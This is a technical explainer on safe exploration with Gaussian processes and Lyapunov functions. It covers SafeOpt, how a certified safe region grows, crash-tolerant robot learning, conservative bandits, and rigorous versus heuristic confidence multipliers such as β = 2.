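# Safe exploration with Gaussian processes and Lyapunov functions

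## How a region known to be safe can be enlarged by measurement

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown system without running a harmful experiment. It arises when trials take place on a real machine, a patient or an industrial process, where a bad trial can break something or hurt someone. One family of methods starts from a few settings that experts trust, measures how the system responds there, and uses a statistical model to work out which neighbouring settings must be safe too. The model is usually a Gaussian process (GP), which gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every input. For systems that move through a series of states, some methods add a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that falls at every step if the system is returning to rest.

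In a typical case, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. The controller has two adjustable numbers, called gains. One multiplies the drone's distance from its target, the other multiplies its velocity, and the sum sets the angle at which the drone should tilt. In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and a formula scored five seconds of flight. The search covered 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1. The starting pair, (−0.4, −0.4), flew poorly but stably. Lower gains made the drone unstable, and positive gains, which the experimenters deliberately included, were certain to crash it.

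Ordinary Bayesian optimization fits a model to past trials and uses it to pick the next one. It would have begun with the gains (0.1, 0.1), because the model was most uncertain there, but that pair makes the drone unstable. The safe method ran 30 trials, and none fell below the minimum performance the experimenters had set. So before each flight, the method had some basis for classifying an untried pair of gains as safe.

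### Why measurements alone are not enough

Even if every pair flown so far has scored well, the data cannot rule out a function that matches all the recorded scores exactly but drops sharply at a pair nobody has flown. Further trials do not help, because the same is true of any pair that remains untried.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, formulated the problem as most later work does. An unknown function f assigns a value to each input in a set D. In round t the learner picks an input x_t and observes f(x_t) plus noise. Every input it picks must satisfy f(x_t) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold. They write that the task is "hopeless" without assumptions about f, and they make three that recur throughout the field.

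One requirement is a safe seed, which is one or more points known to be safe before learning starts. Statistics can't supply it, because there are no data before the first trial. According to Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, robot engineers can often get a seed from a simulation or from knowledge of the machine, though it usually performs poorly. That is acceptable, but the seed must exceed the safety threshold by some margin. In the drone experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues could not set the threshold equal to the starting controller's score, because then no neighbouring parameter pair could have qualified as safe.

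The function must also change by only a limited amount between similar settings. This assumption lets us use a measurement at one setting to infer that a similar, untried setting is safe, and most of the mathematics below is about how to state it.

The noise has to be limited as well, or a single lucky reading could make a dangerous setting look safe. Sui and colleagues assume for their proof that the errors average zero and never exceed a known size. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig allow "sub-Gaussian" noise, whose large errors are at least as rare as those of a bell curve of some known width. Neither assumption covers a sensor that occasionally returns a wild value. On the drone, the noise came mostly from small differences in where each flight began, and the team put its standard deviation at 10% of the starting controller's score.

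### A limit on the slope

The plainest way to limit variation is a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the function can change per unit of distance:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \, d(x, x')$$

where d is the distance between two inputs. If a setting scores 5, the threshold is 3 and L is 10, then every setting within 0.2 is safe, because the score cannot drop by more than 2 over that distance. With noisy measurements the true score is uncertain, so the calculation has to start from a cautious estimate. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, state the rule in general form: an untried x is safe if some safe x′ has a lower confidence bound ℓ(x′) for which ℓ(x′) − L d(x′, x) ≥ h.

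An engineer can interpret L physically as a maximum rate of change, but finding its value is harder. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that estimating L from data requires measuring the function, and those measurements already have to be safe. The value of L must therefore come from outside the experiment.

### Gaussian process regression

The rule needs a lower bound ℓ, and GP regression is the usual way to get one. Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed, all but one used a GP as the model. A GP treats the function's values at different inputs as random quantities with a joint bell-curve distribution. How strongly two of those values go together depends on the kernel k(x, x′), a function that the user chooses.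 After t measurements y_t, the predicted value (the posterior mean) and its variance at any input x are

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y_t$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_t(x)$$

Here k_t(x) lists the kernel values between x and each input already tried, K_t is the matrix of kernel values among the tried inputs, σ_n² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of past measurements, with the most weight on those whose inputs are closely related to x under the kernel. The variance starts at k(x, x) before any data and shrinks as measurements accumulate nearby.

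The measured values y_t do not appear in the second formula, so as long as the kernel stays fixed, the uncertainty depends on where the measurements were taken and not on their values. A reading far from the model's prediction moves the mean but does not widen the interval. A GP with the wrong kernel can therefore have a narrow interval around a wrong value, and neither formula makes the error detectable.

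The mean and variance define an interval, mean ± β × standard deviation, where β is the confidence multiplier. The drone experiment used β = 2. Choosing β so that the interval provably contains the true function everywhere requires further assumptions about that function.

### What the kernel and the length scale do

Most kernels in use fall towards zero as two inputs move apart, and the length scale sets how quickly. Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a Matérn kernel for the drone. With the prior variance set to 1, it reads

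$$k(x, x') = (1 + \sqrt{3}\, r)\, e^{-\sqrt{3}\, r}, \qquad r = \frac{d(x,x')}{\text{length scale}}$$

They set the length scale to 0.05 for both gains because they assumed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 leads to very different performance.

For example, with this kernel, a threshold of 0, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a single measurement of 2 at the seed, the formulas give the following results at various distances from the seed.

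| Distance from seed | Kernel value | Predicted value | Standard deviation | Lower bound (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.89 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| 0.03 | 0.72 | 1.43 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.99 | −1.70 |

One measurement certifies settings as safe out to a distance of about 0.03. At 0.05 the prediction is well above the threshold, but its confidence interval extends below the threshold, so that setting can't be tried until there is a closer measurement. If a second trial near 0.03 went well, it would move the frontier outward again, which is how a safe region grows.

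Doubling the length scale to 0.10 while keeping the same measurement doubles every distance in the table, because the kernel depends only on the ratio r. The certified region then reaches 0.06 instead of 0.03, although the drone has not changed. If the true function varies on the shorter scale, the settings between 0.03 and 0.06 are certified only because the assumed length scale is wrong.

The kernel also explains why ordinary Bayesian optimization would have chosen the far corner. The kernel's value between the starting pair (−0.4, −0.4) and that corner (0.1, 0.1) is below one billionth, so flights at the starting pair give practically no information about the corner. Ordinary Bayesian optimization favors points this uncertain, while a safe method has to exclude them because they might be unsafe.

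In practice, users often fit the length scale to the data. Stenger and colleagues warn that such fits can be poor when there are few observations, especially early in a run, and a safe learner starts with little more than its seed.

### Slope and complexity are different limits

The proofs behind these methods usually rest on a second measure of variation, the RKHS norm. The letters stand for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is the collection of functions that can be built from a given kernel. The building blocks are bumps: k(·, x₁) is a bump with the shape of the kernel centred on x₁. A function made of several bumps with heights α₁, α₂ and so on has the norm

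$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j)}$$

and limits of such sums fill out the rest of the space. The norm is a single number for how complex the function is as measured by that kernel. The assumption is that it does not exceed some bound B.

A bound B on the RKHS norm is different from a limit on slope. A single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. A hundred such bumps, spaced too far apart to overlap, have a norm of 10, although the steepest slope is the same. The norm grows because it adds up contributions from the whole domain, while the Lipschitz constant depends only on the steepest point. The norm also depends on the kernel, so a value of B is meaningful only when the kernel and its length scale are specified.

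For smooth kernels, a bound on the norm implies a bound on the slope. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, derive this from the inequality

$$|f(x) - f(x')|^2 \le \|f\|_k^2 \,\big(k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')\big)$$

The bracket is small when x and x′ are highly correlated under the kernel, so the function values at the two points cannot be far apart. For the Matérn kernel above, the inequality gives a slope limit of L = √3 B / length scale. A function can have a slope limit without having a finite B, however. For example, |x| has a slope limit of 1, but no finite B holds for it under the squared exponential kernel, because that kernel's space contains only very smooth functions and |x| has a kink.

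Sui and colleagues note that on a finite set of inputs, every function has a finite norm under any of a broad class of kernels, so assuming a finite norm there is a weak assumption. But a guarantee requires a specific bound B on the norm, which Fiedler and colleagues judge very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge. Even an engineer with a feel for how fast a drone's performance can change with a gain is unlikely to have one for the square root of the double sum that defines the norm.

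### How far a safe learner can get

Even with all the assumptions in place and true, part of the safe territory may stay closed. Sui and colleagues make this exact. Suppose a learner can measure safe settings repeatedly until it has f there to within an error ε. Starting from a set S of safe points, the points it can establish as safe in one step are

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x \in D : f(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h \ \text{ for some } x' \in S\}$$

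Applying the same operation to the result gives the points reachable within two steps. Repeating it until no more points are added gives the reachable safe region, written R̄_ε(S₀) for a seed set S₀. The learner cannot compute this region because the formula depends on the true f, which the learner does not know, but the region serves as a benchmark for algorithms.

With a Lipschitz constant L = 10, a safety threshold h = 0 and a tolerance ε = 0.1, measuring a seed whose true value is 1 can establish that every point within 0.09 of it is safe. If the function is 1.5 at the edge of that region, the next step can cover 0.14. If it is 0.3, the next step covers only 0.02, and if it is 0.1, the region cannot grow from there. On a grid with points 0.01 apart, expansion stops sooner, because reaching the next point requires a value of at least 0.2. Some safe settings will therefore never be certified.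 Choosing a larger L for caution makes this worse, since doubling L halves every step.

The chain also cannot pass over unsafe settings, because if x qualifies by its distance from x′, everything closer to x′ qualifies too. If a band of unsafe settings separates the seed from a second safe area, no number of trials will reach that area, even though it may contain the best setting overall. Reaching it requires another seed on the far side, which may not be available.

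Sui and colleagues therefore aim for the best value within the reachable region rather than the global optimum. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, comes within ε of that value with high probability if the assumptions hold. They argue that no learner limited to an accuracy of ε can certify anything beyond the region. This is true if the learner can generalize only from the slope limit. Richer knowledge, such as knowing that the function is periodic, could in principle justify certifying points outside the region.

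Staying safe can put better values out of reach, as their simulations show. They drew 100 random functions on a 50 × 50 grid, ran each algorithm from 100 different safe seeds per function, and measured how far the best value found fell short of the best value a safe learner could reach. The average shortfall was negative for an algorithm with no safety constraint, because it found values better than any a safe learner could have reached. It also sampled a number of unsafe points.

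### Where the ideas came from

The core statistical ideas come from research on bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown, noisy payoffs. In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009; conference version 2010), Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues analysed GP-UCB, a simple rule that always tries the input with the highest value of mean + β × standard deviation. They proved that for common kernels the average loss compared with the best input tends to zero. GP-UCB was the unconstrained algorithm in the simulations just described. SafeOpt adopted its confidence intervals and also used their lower edge to test safety. Srinivas and colleagues preferred kernels to a slope limit alone, which they considered too coarse because guarantees based only on Lipschitz continuity weaken rapidly as the number of input variables grows.

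Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues published a similar idea in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2015), the same year as SafeOpt. They had industrial testing in mind and wanted an accurate model of a machine, such as a combustion engine or a gas turbine, rather than its best setting. Their method picks the most informative measurements, uses a GP classifier to tell safe regions from unsafe ones, and comes with an upper bound on the probability of failure.

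In both of these lines of work, each trial starts afresh, but when a robot crosses rough ground, each move determines which moves are possible next. Moldovan and Abbeel studied this case in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), where actions carry a system from state to state with certain probabilities. They noted that most exploration algorithms assume every state can be reached from every other, which is false for a helicopter that has crashed or a skier in a valley without a lift. They called a policy safe if the system, recalled at an arbitrary moment, could still return to its home state with at least a chosen probability. Checking this exactly is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so their algorithm enforces a stricter but tractable condition. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later combined the requirement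 that the system be able to return with the GP approach and tried it on a rover exploring an unknown map.

The oldest part of the method comes from control theory. In his 1892 thesis, Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that a suitable energy-like function can prove that a moving system settles back to rest, without anyone solving the equations of motion. The proof needs a model of the system, and the model may be wrong. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues therefore split the dynamics into a known part and an unknown remainder, and learned the remainder with a GP. They started from a small zone around the resting point where the controller already works. As measurements came in, they enlarged the region from which the system is guaranteed to return to rest, though so far only in simulation. They assume that the measurement noise is bounded and that the unknown remainder has a bounded RKHS norm, which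 limits how much it can vary.

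## Stating the safety requirement and choosing the kind of method

A guarantee of safe exploration applies to one mathematical definition of "safe", which someone has to write before the first experiment. They must decide what one trial consists of, which measured quantity represents safety, what its threshold is, which settings form the safe seed, and whether the system can return to the same starting condition after each trial.

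### What counts as one trial

In controller tuning, a trial is a run of fixed length with fixed controller settings. Stenger and colleagues advise choosing a run that closely resembles the job the system will later do. In their example, a cart balances a pole for 30 seconds while the cart's target position jumps three times. Sensors record the whole trajectory, and a formula turns it into one score.

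The length of the run affects whether a controller's score shows that it is unsafe. In the drone experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues expected unstable controllers to score much worse than stable ones if the run was long enough. A controller that causes a slowly growing oscillation could score acceptably over five seconds and still crash the drone in the tenth second.

Whether the seed is safe also depends on the trial. Gains that are safe for a one-metre move may be unsafe for a three-metre move, so anyone who changes the trial has to check the seed again.

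SafeOpt also assumes that a trial does not change the system's state. Sui and colleagues credit this restriction for their simpler algorithm and stronger guarantees. A drone that returns to the same point before each flight nearly meets the assumption, but its battery still drains, and the same controller gains may perform differently when the charge is low. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat such conditions as extra inputs to the model, which requires at least one setting known to be safe under every condition that occurs.

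### A floor on performance or separate limits

The simplest safety requirement is a minimum performance score. For the drone, the rule was to try no controller that performed significantly worse than the starting one, so the threshold came from the starting controller's score rather than a physical limit. A flight that scored slightly below the threshold would not necessarily have been dangerous, and a score above it makes stability likely but does not prove it.

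Performance and safety can also conflict. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, a controller with high gains can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot or require more than the motors can deliver. A similar problem arises in medicine, where Sui and colleagues want to find electrical stimulation patterns that help patients with spinal cord injuries without ever causing pain. Their formulation uses a single function for both performance and safety, so the method can avoid a painful pattern only if that pattern gets a low score.

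The alternative is to measure each danger separately. Most dangers concern every moment of a trial, while a GP of the kind described so far predicts one number per setting. The usual solution is to record the worst moment. If s_k is the system's state at moment k of a trial with setting x, and m(s) is the margin by which a state respects the limit, then

$$g(x) = \min_{k = 0, \dots, N} m(s_k)$$

and the requirement is g(x) ≥ 0. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall and its recorded distances are 2.0, 1.1, 0.4 and 1.3 m. The average is a comfortable 1.2 m, but g is −0.1, so the trial was unsafe. The recorded minimum can still miss a closer approach between two sensor readings.

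If the margin at every moment of a trial changes with the setting at a rate of at most L, so does the minimum over the trial, which therefore has the same Lipschitz constant. But the worst moment can switch from one part of the trial to another as the setting changes, and the minimum can have a kink where it does. Over a continuous range of settings, a kink rules out any finite RKHS norm bound B under the squared exponential kernel, as it did for |x|, and under the Matérn kernel used on the drone. Limits on the worst moment are therefore easier to reconcile with a slope assumption than with a norm assumption.

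Separate limits also require more preparation, because each needs its own threshold and smoothness assumptions, and the seed must satisfy every limit. An extension of SafeOpt can handle several limits at once. Limits that an engineer can check by calculation, such as a known stability condition, don't need to be learned, so the engineer can remove the settings that break them from the search.

### What the guarantee covers

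For SafeOpt, the guarantee has the form

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\, f(x_t) \ge h \ \text{ for all } t \ge 1 \,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where δ is a failure probability that the user chooses. The "for all" stands inside the probability. With δ = 0.01, the chance that the run contains any unsafe trial at all is at most 1%, however long the run is.

A limit of 1% on each trial would be much weaker. Over 30 trials with independent failures, the chance of at least one failure would be about 26%. In practice, many users set the confidence multiplier β to a constant, which, as Berkenkamp and colleagues note, roughly bounds the failure probability per trial and not over the whole run. Fiedler and colleagues argue that someone who picks a constant β arbitrarily or from past experience is no longer working under hard safety, where no unsafe trial is acceptable, and is instead doing a form of cautious optimization.

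The probability refers to the noise in the data. Fiedler and colleagues stress that the function is fixed but unknown. If someone repeated the whole run many times on the same machine with fresh noise, at most a fraction δ of the runs would include an unsafe trial. δ does not include the chance that the assumed kernel or norm bound is wrong.

### Readings that look like violations

The guarantee applies to the underlying value f(x_t), and a noisy reading can fall below the threshold even when that value does not. Fiedler and colleagues describe a case where this would happen often. The noise adds or subtracts a fixed amount with equal probability, and the function lies just above the threshold over a large area. The edge of the safe set will probably run through that area, and the algorithm will probably sample there. About half of those readings will fall below the threshold, although every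 setting is safe. If each one triggers an emergency stop by the operator, the false alarms become expensive.

Their remedy is a wider noise margin. In their method, which relies on a slope limit and a noise limit, a reading y at a setting x′ certifies another setting x if

$$y - E - L\,d(x', x) \ge h$$

where E is the margin for noise. If the noise never exceeds b, then E = b ensures that the underlying value at x is at least h. Setting E = 2b ensures that it is at least h + b, so no reading taken there can fall below h. With a reading of 5, a threshold of 3, L = 10 and b = 0.5, the first choice certifies settings out to a distance of 0.15 and the second only to 0.10. The seed needs the same extra margin, because the rule does not apply to it. Fiedler and colleagues leave the choice of E to the user. Neither choice works if b is wrong, and noise that follows a bell curve has no upper limit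 b.

Calling such a reading a false alarm also assumes that the error comes from the sensor. On the drone, it came mostly from varying starting positions, so a low score usually meant that the flight itself had gone worse. If a single bad trial can cause the harm, the requirement should apply to each trial's actual outcome. In their review, Stenger and colleagues accordingly require the noisy value to stay within its limit in every trial. The standard SafeOpt guarantee does not ensure this, but doubling the margin does if the noise is bounded.

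### Which kind of method suits which task

The choice depends mainly on whether each trial can start afresh and on how much the user already knows about the system's dynamics.

| Task | Kind of method | Needed before the first trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tune controller settings over repeated trials | SafeOpt-type algorithm | A repeatable trial and a safe seed |
| Move through a space of states, such as unknown terrain | Exploration that also checks the way back | Safe starting states and some knowledge of where each move leads |
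| Keep a system close to a resting point | Lyapunov function with a learned model | An approximate model and a controller that works near that point |
| Plan a series of actions | Planning with a learned model | An approximate model and limits on its error |

SafeOpt-type algorithms need the least knowledge of the machine. They treat everything between the controller settings and the final score as a black box, so Berkenkamp and colleagues could tune the drone without knowing how its proprietary on-board controller worked. But these algorithms act only between trials, so they cannot correct a bad choice once a flight has begun, and any protection during the flight has to come from elsewhere.

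Methods that use a model of the dynamics can analyze each moment of a run. Some keep the controller stable for every model that the remaining uncertainty allows, while others keep the system inside a safe set of states. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that both approaches need, from the start, a model and a description of its errors that are accurate enough to guarantee stability. An engineer who has a good model but knows little about how gains affect the score may prefer these methods. SafeOpt is the more natural choice when the controller is proprietary and the test is repeatable.

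If the system cannot be reset to its starting point, safety also depends on the route it takes. Kim and colleagues describe two extra conditions for this case. The system must be able to reach a state without passing through an unsafe one, and then return to a known safe state, much as Moldovan and Abbeel required. Sui and colleagues warn that this more general problem needs far more complex algorithms and that a safe policy does not always exist.

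### When some failures are acceptable

A hard safety requirement slows learning and can put the best settings out of reach, so it helps to know how serious a failure would be. Kim and colleagues separate safety constraints, whose violation breaks equipment or harms someone, from feasibility constraints, which only determine whether a result is useful in practice. They also give each problem a budget of failures, which is zero when no unsafe trial is tolerable but can be fairly large when a failure only means that an expensive simulation crashed.

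A robot that falls over without damage is a case in between. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) taught a small four-legged robot to jump as high as possible. High jumps draw a large current, and too much current lowers the voltage and shuts down the motors, so the robot crashes on landing. The team did not know in advance how much current was too much, and a failed jump gave no measurement of height or current.

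Their method fits a GP to the current. After a successful jump, the model receives the measured current and the information that it was below the unknown limit c. After a crash, it receives only the information that the current was above c. The algorithm estimates c from the data along with the GP's other settings, and the probability that an untried setting x will succeed is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)$$

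where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve and μ and σ are the GP's prediction and standard deviation for the current. To choose the next jump, the algorithm multiplies this probability by the improvement it expects. A risky setting can therefore win if the expected gain is large enough, which a SafeOpt-type algorithm would never allow.

The robot made 50 jumps with different values of four gains, and ten jumps with high gains ended in a crash. The best setting was close to the region of failures. When Marco and colleagues repeated that setting ten times, the robot reached 0.78 m on average, compared with 0.65 m for the best jump after manual tuning. They estimated the critical current, summed over the motors, at about 112 A, and the best jump needed about 104 A, so a limit set too cautiously by hand could have kept the search from finding that jump.

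Another comparison used a simulated problem with two inputs, in which safe and unsafe squares alternate. All of SafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 79% of the crash-tolerant method's, but SafeOpt never left the square it started in, so it could not find better values in the other safe squares.

For a business, a bad day may be affordable as long as the total holds up. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. If the current version earns μ₀ per round on average and the version chosen in round s earns μ(s), the requirement is

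$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(s) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \quad \text{for every } t$$

with α = 0.1. Each round with the current version adds αμ₀ to a reserve, and the algorithm tries an alternative only if a cautious estimate shows that the reserve will stay above zero. After nine rounds with the current version, the company can afford one round that earns nothing. That is reasonable for revenue but useless for a drone, because nine good flights do not pay for a crash.

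Later work changes what the constraint applies to. Wu and colleagues constrain expected rewards, while *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) constrains the rewards actually received. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every choice to have an expected reward of at least a fixed share of the baseline's. The learner can no longer use earlier rewards to offset a bad round, so the requirement is again close to SafeOpt's floor.

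The weakest safety requirement applies only to the final answer. In constrained Bayesian optimization, as Stenger and colleagues describe it, the algorithm may break the limits during the search as long as the setting it finally recommends respects them with a chosen probability. For example, an engineer who wants a controller that uses as little energy as possible needs a limit on tracking error, because without one the best answer would be to set every gain to zero. But if the tests run in simulation, or on a bench where a large error does no damage, there is no reason to forbid large errors during the search.

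## Computing confidence bounds that hold everywhere at once

The lower bounds that certify settings as safe are only as reliable as the confidence multiplier β used to compute them. The value β = 2, common in ordinary statistics, gives a much weaker guarantee than safe learning requires.

### What two standard deviations leave out

If we drew many functions at random from a GP and kept those that agree with the data, about 95% of them would pass through the usual 95% interval at x. But a drone's response to its gains is one fixed function, and the interval may be wrong most of the time for that function.

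A safe learner also relies on intervals at many settings. A GP treats values at distant inputs as nearly independent, so with 20 well-separated settings, the chance that at least one value lies outside its ±2 standard deviation interval is about 61%. Early errors persist because SafeOpt never removes a setting from the safe set after certifying it.

A per-point bound makes a separate promise for each input and each round:

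$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma_t(x)\,\big] \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } t$$

A uniform bound makes one promise about all of them together:

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x) \ \text{ for every } x \text{ and } t\,\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

With δ = 0.01 and the drone's 10,000 pairs of gains, the per-point version allows an average of 100 wrong intervals per round. That may be acceptable to someone who picked one setting in advance and wants to predict its score. But a safe learner picks settings because their lower bounds are high, which favours settings whose intervals are too high.

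Choosing inputs during the run also distorts the data. Suppose a learner measures a setting once, moves on if the reading is above a threshold, and otherwise measures again and takes the average. If the threshold equals the true value, the final estimate is too high by about 0.2 noise standard deviations on average, because high readings are never averaged with a second one.

If the function really were a random draw from the GP, the remedy would be cheap. Srinivas and colleagues use the following multiplier for a finite set of |D| inputs:

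$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2 \ln\frac{|D|\,t^2\pi^2}{6\,\delta}}$$

The formula for β keeps the sum of the failure probabilities over all inputs and rounds below δ. For 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, β is 5.4 in the first round and 6.5 in the thirtieth. However, SafeOpt's guarantee concerns a fixed function, which requires formulas for β that include the norm bound B.

### Information gain and the early formulas

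The formulas for a fixed function depend on how much the measurements can reveal. For a set A of inputs with kernel matrix K_A, the information gain is

$$I(A) = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln\det\!\big(I + \sigma_n^{-2} K_A\big)$$

and γ_t is the largest value that any t inputs can give. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise level σ_n of 0.1, one measurement gives 2.3. Taking 25 measurements at the same setting gives only 3.9, while 25 measurements at settings too far apart to inform each other give 57.7. Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, but Srinivas and colleagues show that repeatedly measuring where the GP is most uncertain achieves at least 63% of the maximum.

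For a fixed function, SafeOpt uses the multiplier from their 2010 paper. If B limits the norm itself, it reads

$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)}$$

In Sui and colleagues' formula, B limits the squared norm and β is the square of the multiplier. With t = 10, δ = 0.01 and γ = 1, the multiplier is about 315, so the interval is about ±31 where the standard deviation is 0.1. When the prior variance is 1, a function with a norm of at most 10 must stay within ±10, so this interval is wider than the bound the user had before the first measurement.

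Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, removed the large constant and the cubed logarithm. After t measurements, their multiplier is

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_t + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}$$

Here R is the width of the bell curve in the sub-Gaussian noise assumption. The theorem also requires setting the GP's noise variance slightly above 1. If the real noise level is 0.1 and the prior variance is 1, this gives each measurement far too little weight. With B = 10, the interval after one measurement is still about ±7.3. Rescaling the data and the kernel avoids this, but γ_t remains hard to evaluate. Published results mostly describe how fast it grows, but an algorithm needs its actual value.

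### A multiplier that can be computed

A user doesn't need the largest possible information gain, because the inputs actually measured are known. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, used this to obtain a computable bound, and Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis had already contained a slightly better one. In the notation used here it is

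$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sigma_n}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\det(I + \sigma_n^{-2}K_t)}}{\delta}\right)}$$

The logarithm of the square root is the information gain of the measurements actually taken, so every quantity except the assumed B and R is available during the run. The determinant takes a lot of computation for large data sets, but runs on real machines are usually short. The bound still holds if the assumed noise level σ_n differs from R.

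Two printed versions of the formula contain errors. The 2021 paper leaves out the division by σ_n, which makes β too small when σ_n is below 1. The 2024 paper by Fiedler and colleagues includes the division but at one point omits the square root of the determinant, which makes β slightly too large.

With B = 10, δ = 0.01, R = σ_n = 0.1 and a prior variance of 1, one measurement gives a determinant of 101 and a multiplier β of about 13.7. The standard deviation at the measured setting is 0.0995, so the interval is ±1.37, compared with ±0.20 for β = 2. After 25 measurements at the same setting, β is about 14.1 and the interval is ±0.28, compared with ±0.04 for β = 2. If the 25 measurements had been at unrelated settings, β would have been 21.2.

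These wider intervals can stop exploration. In the earlier example with the drone's kernel, a reading of 2 at the seed certified settings up to 0.03 away with β = 2, but only about 0.003 away with β = 13.7. If the 10,000 pairs of gains form a 100 × 100 grid, neighbouring pairs are 0.007 apart, so the safe set can't grow. More measurements at the seed would not help, because even knowing the function's exact value there would extend the distance only to 0.006 when B = 10. The limit then comes from the assumed complexity of the function, and exploration could proceed only with a smaller B, a longer length scale or a finer grid.

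### Why the bound covers every input and every round

Let w_i(x) be the weight of measurement i in the GP's prediction at x, and ε_i the noise in that measurement. The prediction error then splits into two parts:

$$f(x)-\mu_t(x) = \Big[f(x) - \sum_i w_i(x) f(x_i)\Big] - \sum_i w_i(x)\,\varepsilon_i$$

The bracket is the error that would remain if the measurements had no noise. For a function whose norm is at most B, it is never larger than Bσ_t(x), which explains the first term of β. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the noise part:

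$$\Big|\sum_i w_i(x)\,\varepsilon_i\Big| \le \frac{\sigma_t(x)}{\sigma_n}\, Z_t, \qquad Z_t^2 = \varepsilon^\top K_t (K_t + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\varepsilon$$

Z_t does not depend on x, so one limit on Z_t covers all inputs at once.

Chowdhury and Gopalan cover all rounds with an argument that works like a betting game. A gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and bets on the noise in each measurement. Before the measurement at x_i, the gambler chooses a stake g(x_i), and the result multiplies the fortune by exp(g(x_i)ε_i/R − g(x_i)²/2). The assumption on the noise makes this factor at most 1 on average, even when earlier results determine x_i, because the learner chooses x_i before the new noise occurs.

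Now average the fortunes over many stake functions g, drawn at random from a GP with kernel k/σ_n². The average has an exact formula:

$$M_t = \frac{\exp\!\big(Z_t^2/2R^2\big)}{\sqrt{\det(I+\sigma_n^{-2}K_t)}}$$

If a fortune M_t starts at 1 and does not grow on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ, over all rounds, is at most δ. Solving M_t < 1/δ for Z_t and dividing by σ_n gives the second term of the multiplier.

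### How often β = 2 fails

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that every earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type algorithm that they knew of replaced the proven multiplier with a heuristic, usually a constant such as 2. In a longer 2024 paper, Fiedler and colleagues tested how often intervals with β = 2 contain the whole function.

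They generated 100 random functions on the range from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10 under a squared exponential kernel. For each function, they produced 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a GP with the correct kernel and length scale to each data set. They then checked on a fine grid whether the function left the interval anywhere. Each function did so in an average of 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

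That standard deviation is close to the largest possible for this average, which is about 4,450. The bound must therefore have failed in nearly all data sets for some functions, and in almost none for many others. The 27% failure rate doesn't reliably predict how often the bound will fail on a particular machine, because that depends mostly on which function the machine has.

The set-up also explains some of the failures. According to the paper, the measured inputs lay between 0 and 1, while the check covered the whole range from −2 to 2. Far from the data, the interval with β = 2 is about ±2, but a function with a norm of 10 can reach much larger values. A failure there does not necessarily lead to an unsafe trial, though full SafeOpt runs with β = 2 also produced many unsafe trials.

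The computable bound did much better when Fiedler and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 50 functions, with 10,000 data sets each. With the correct kernel, the interval contained the whole function every time, even at δ = 0.1. That setting allows failure in up to 10% of cases, so the bound is probably wider than those functions require. But the guarantee has to hold for the worst function with the given norm, which a random sample may not include.

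### Tighter bounds since 2025

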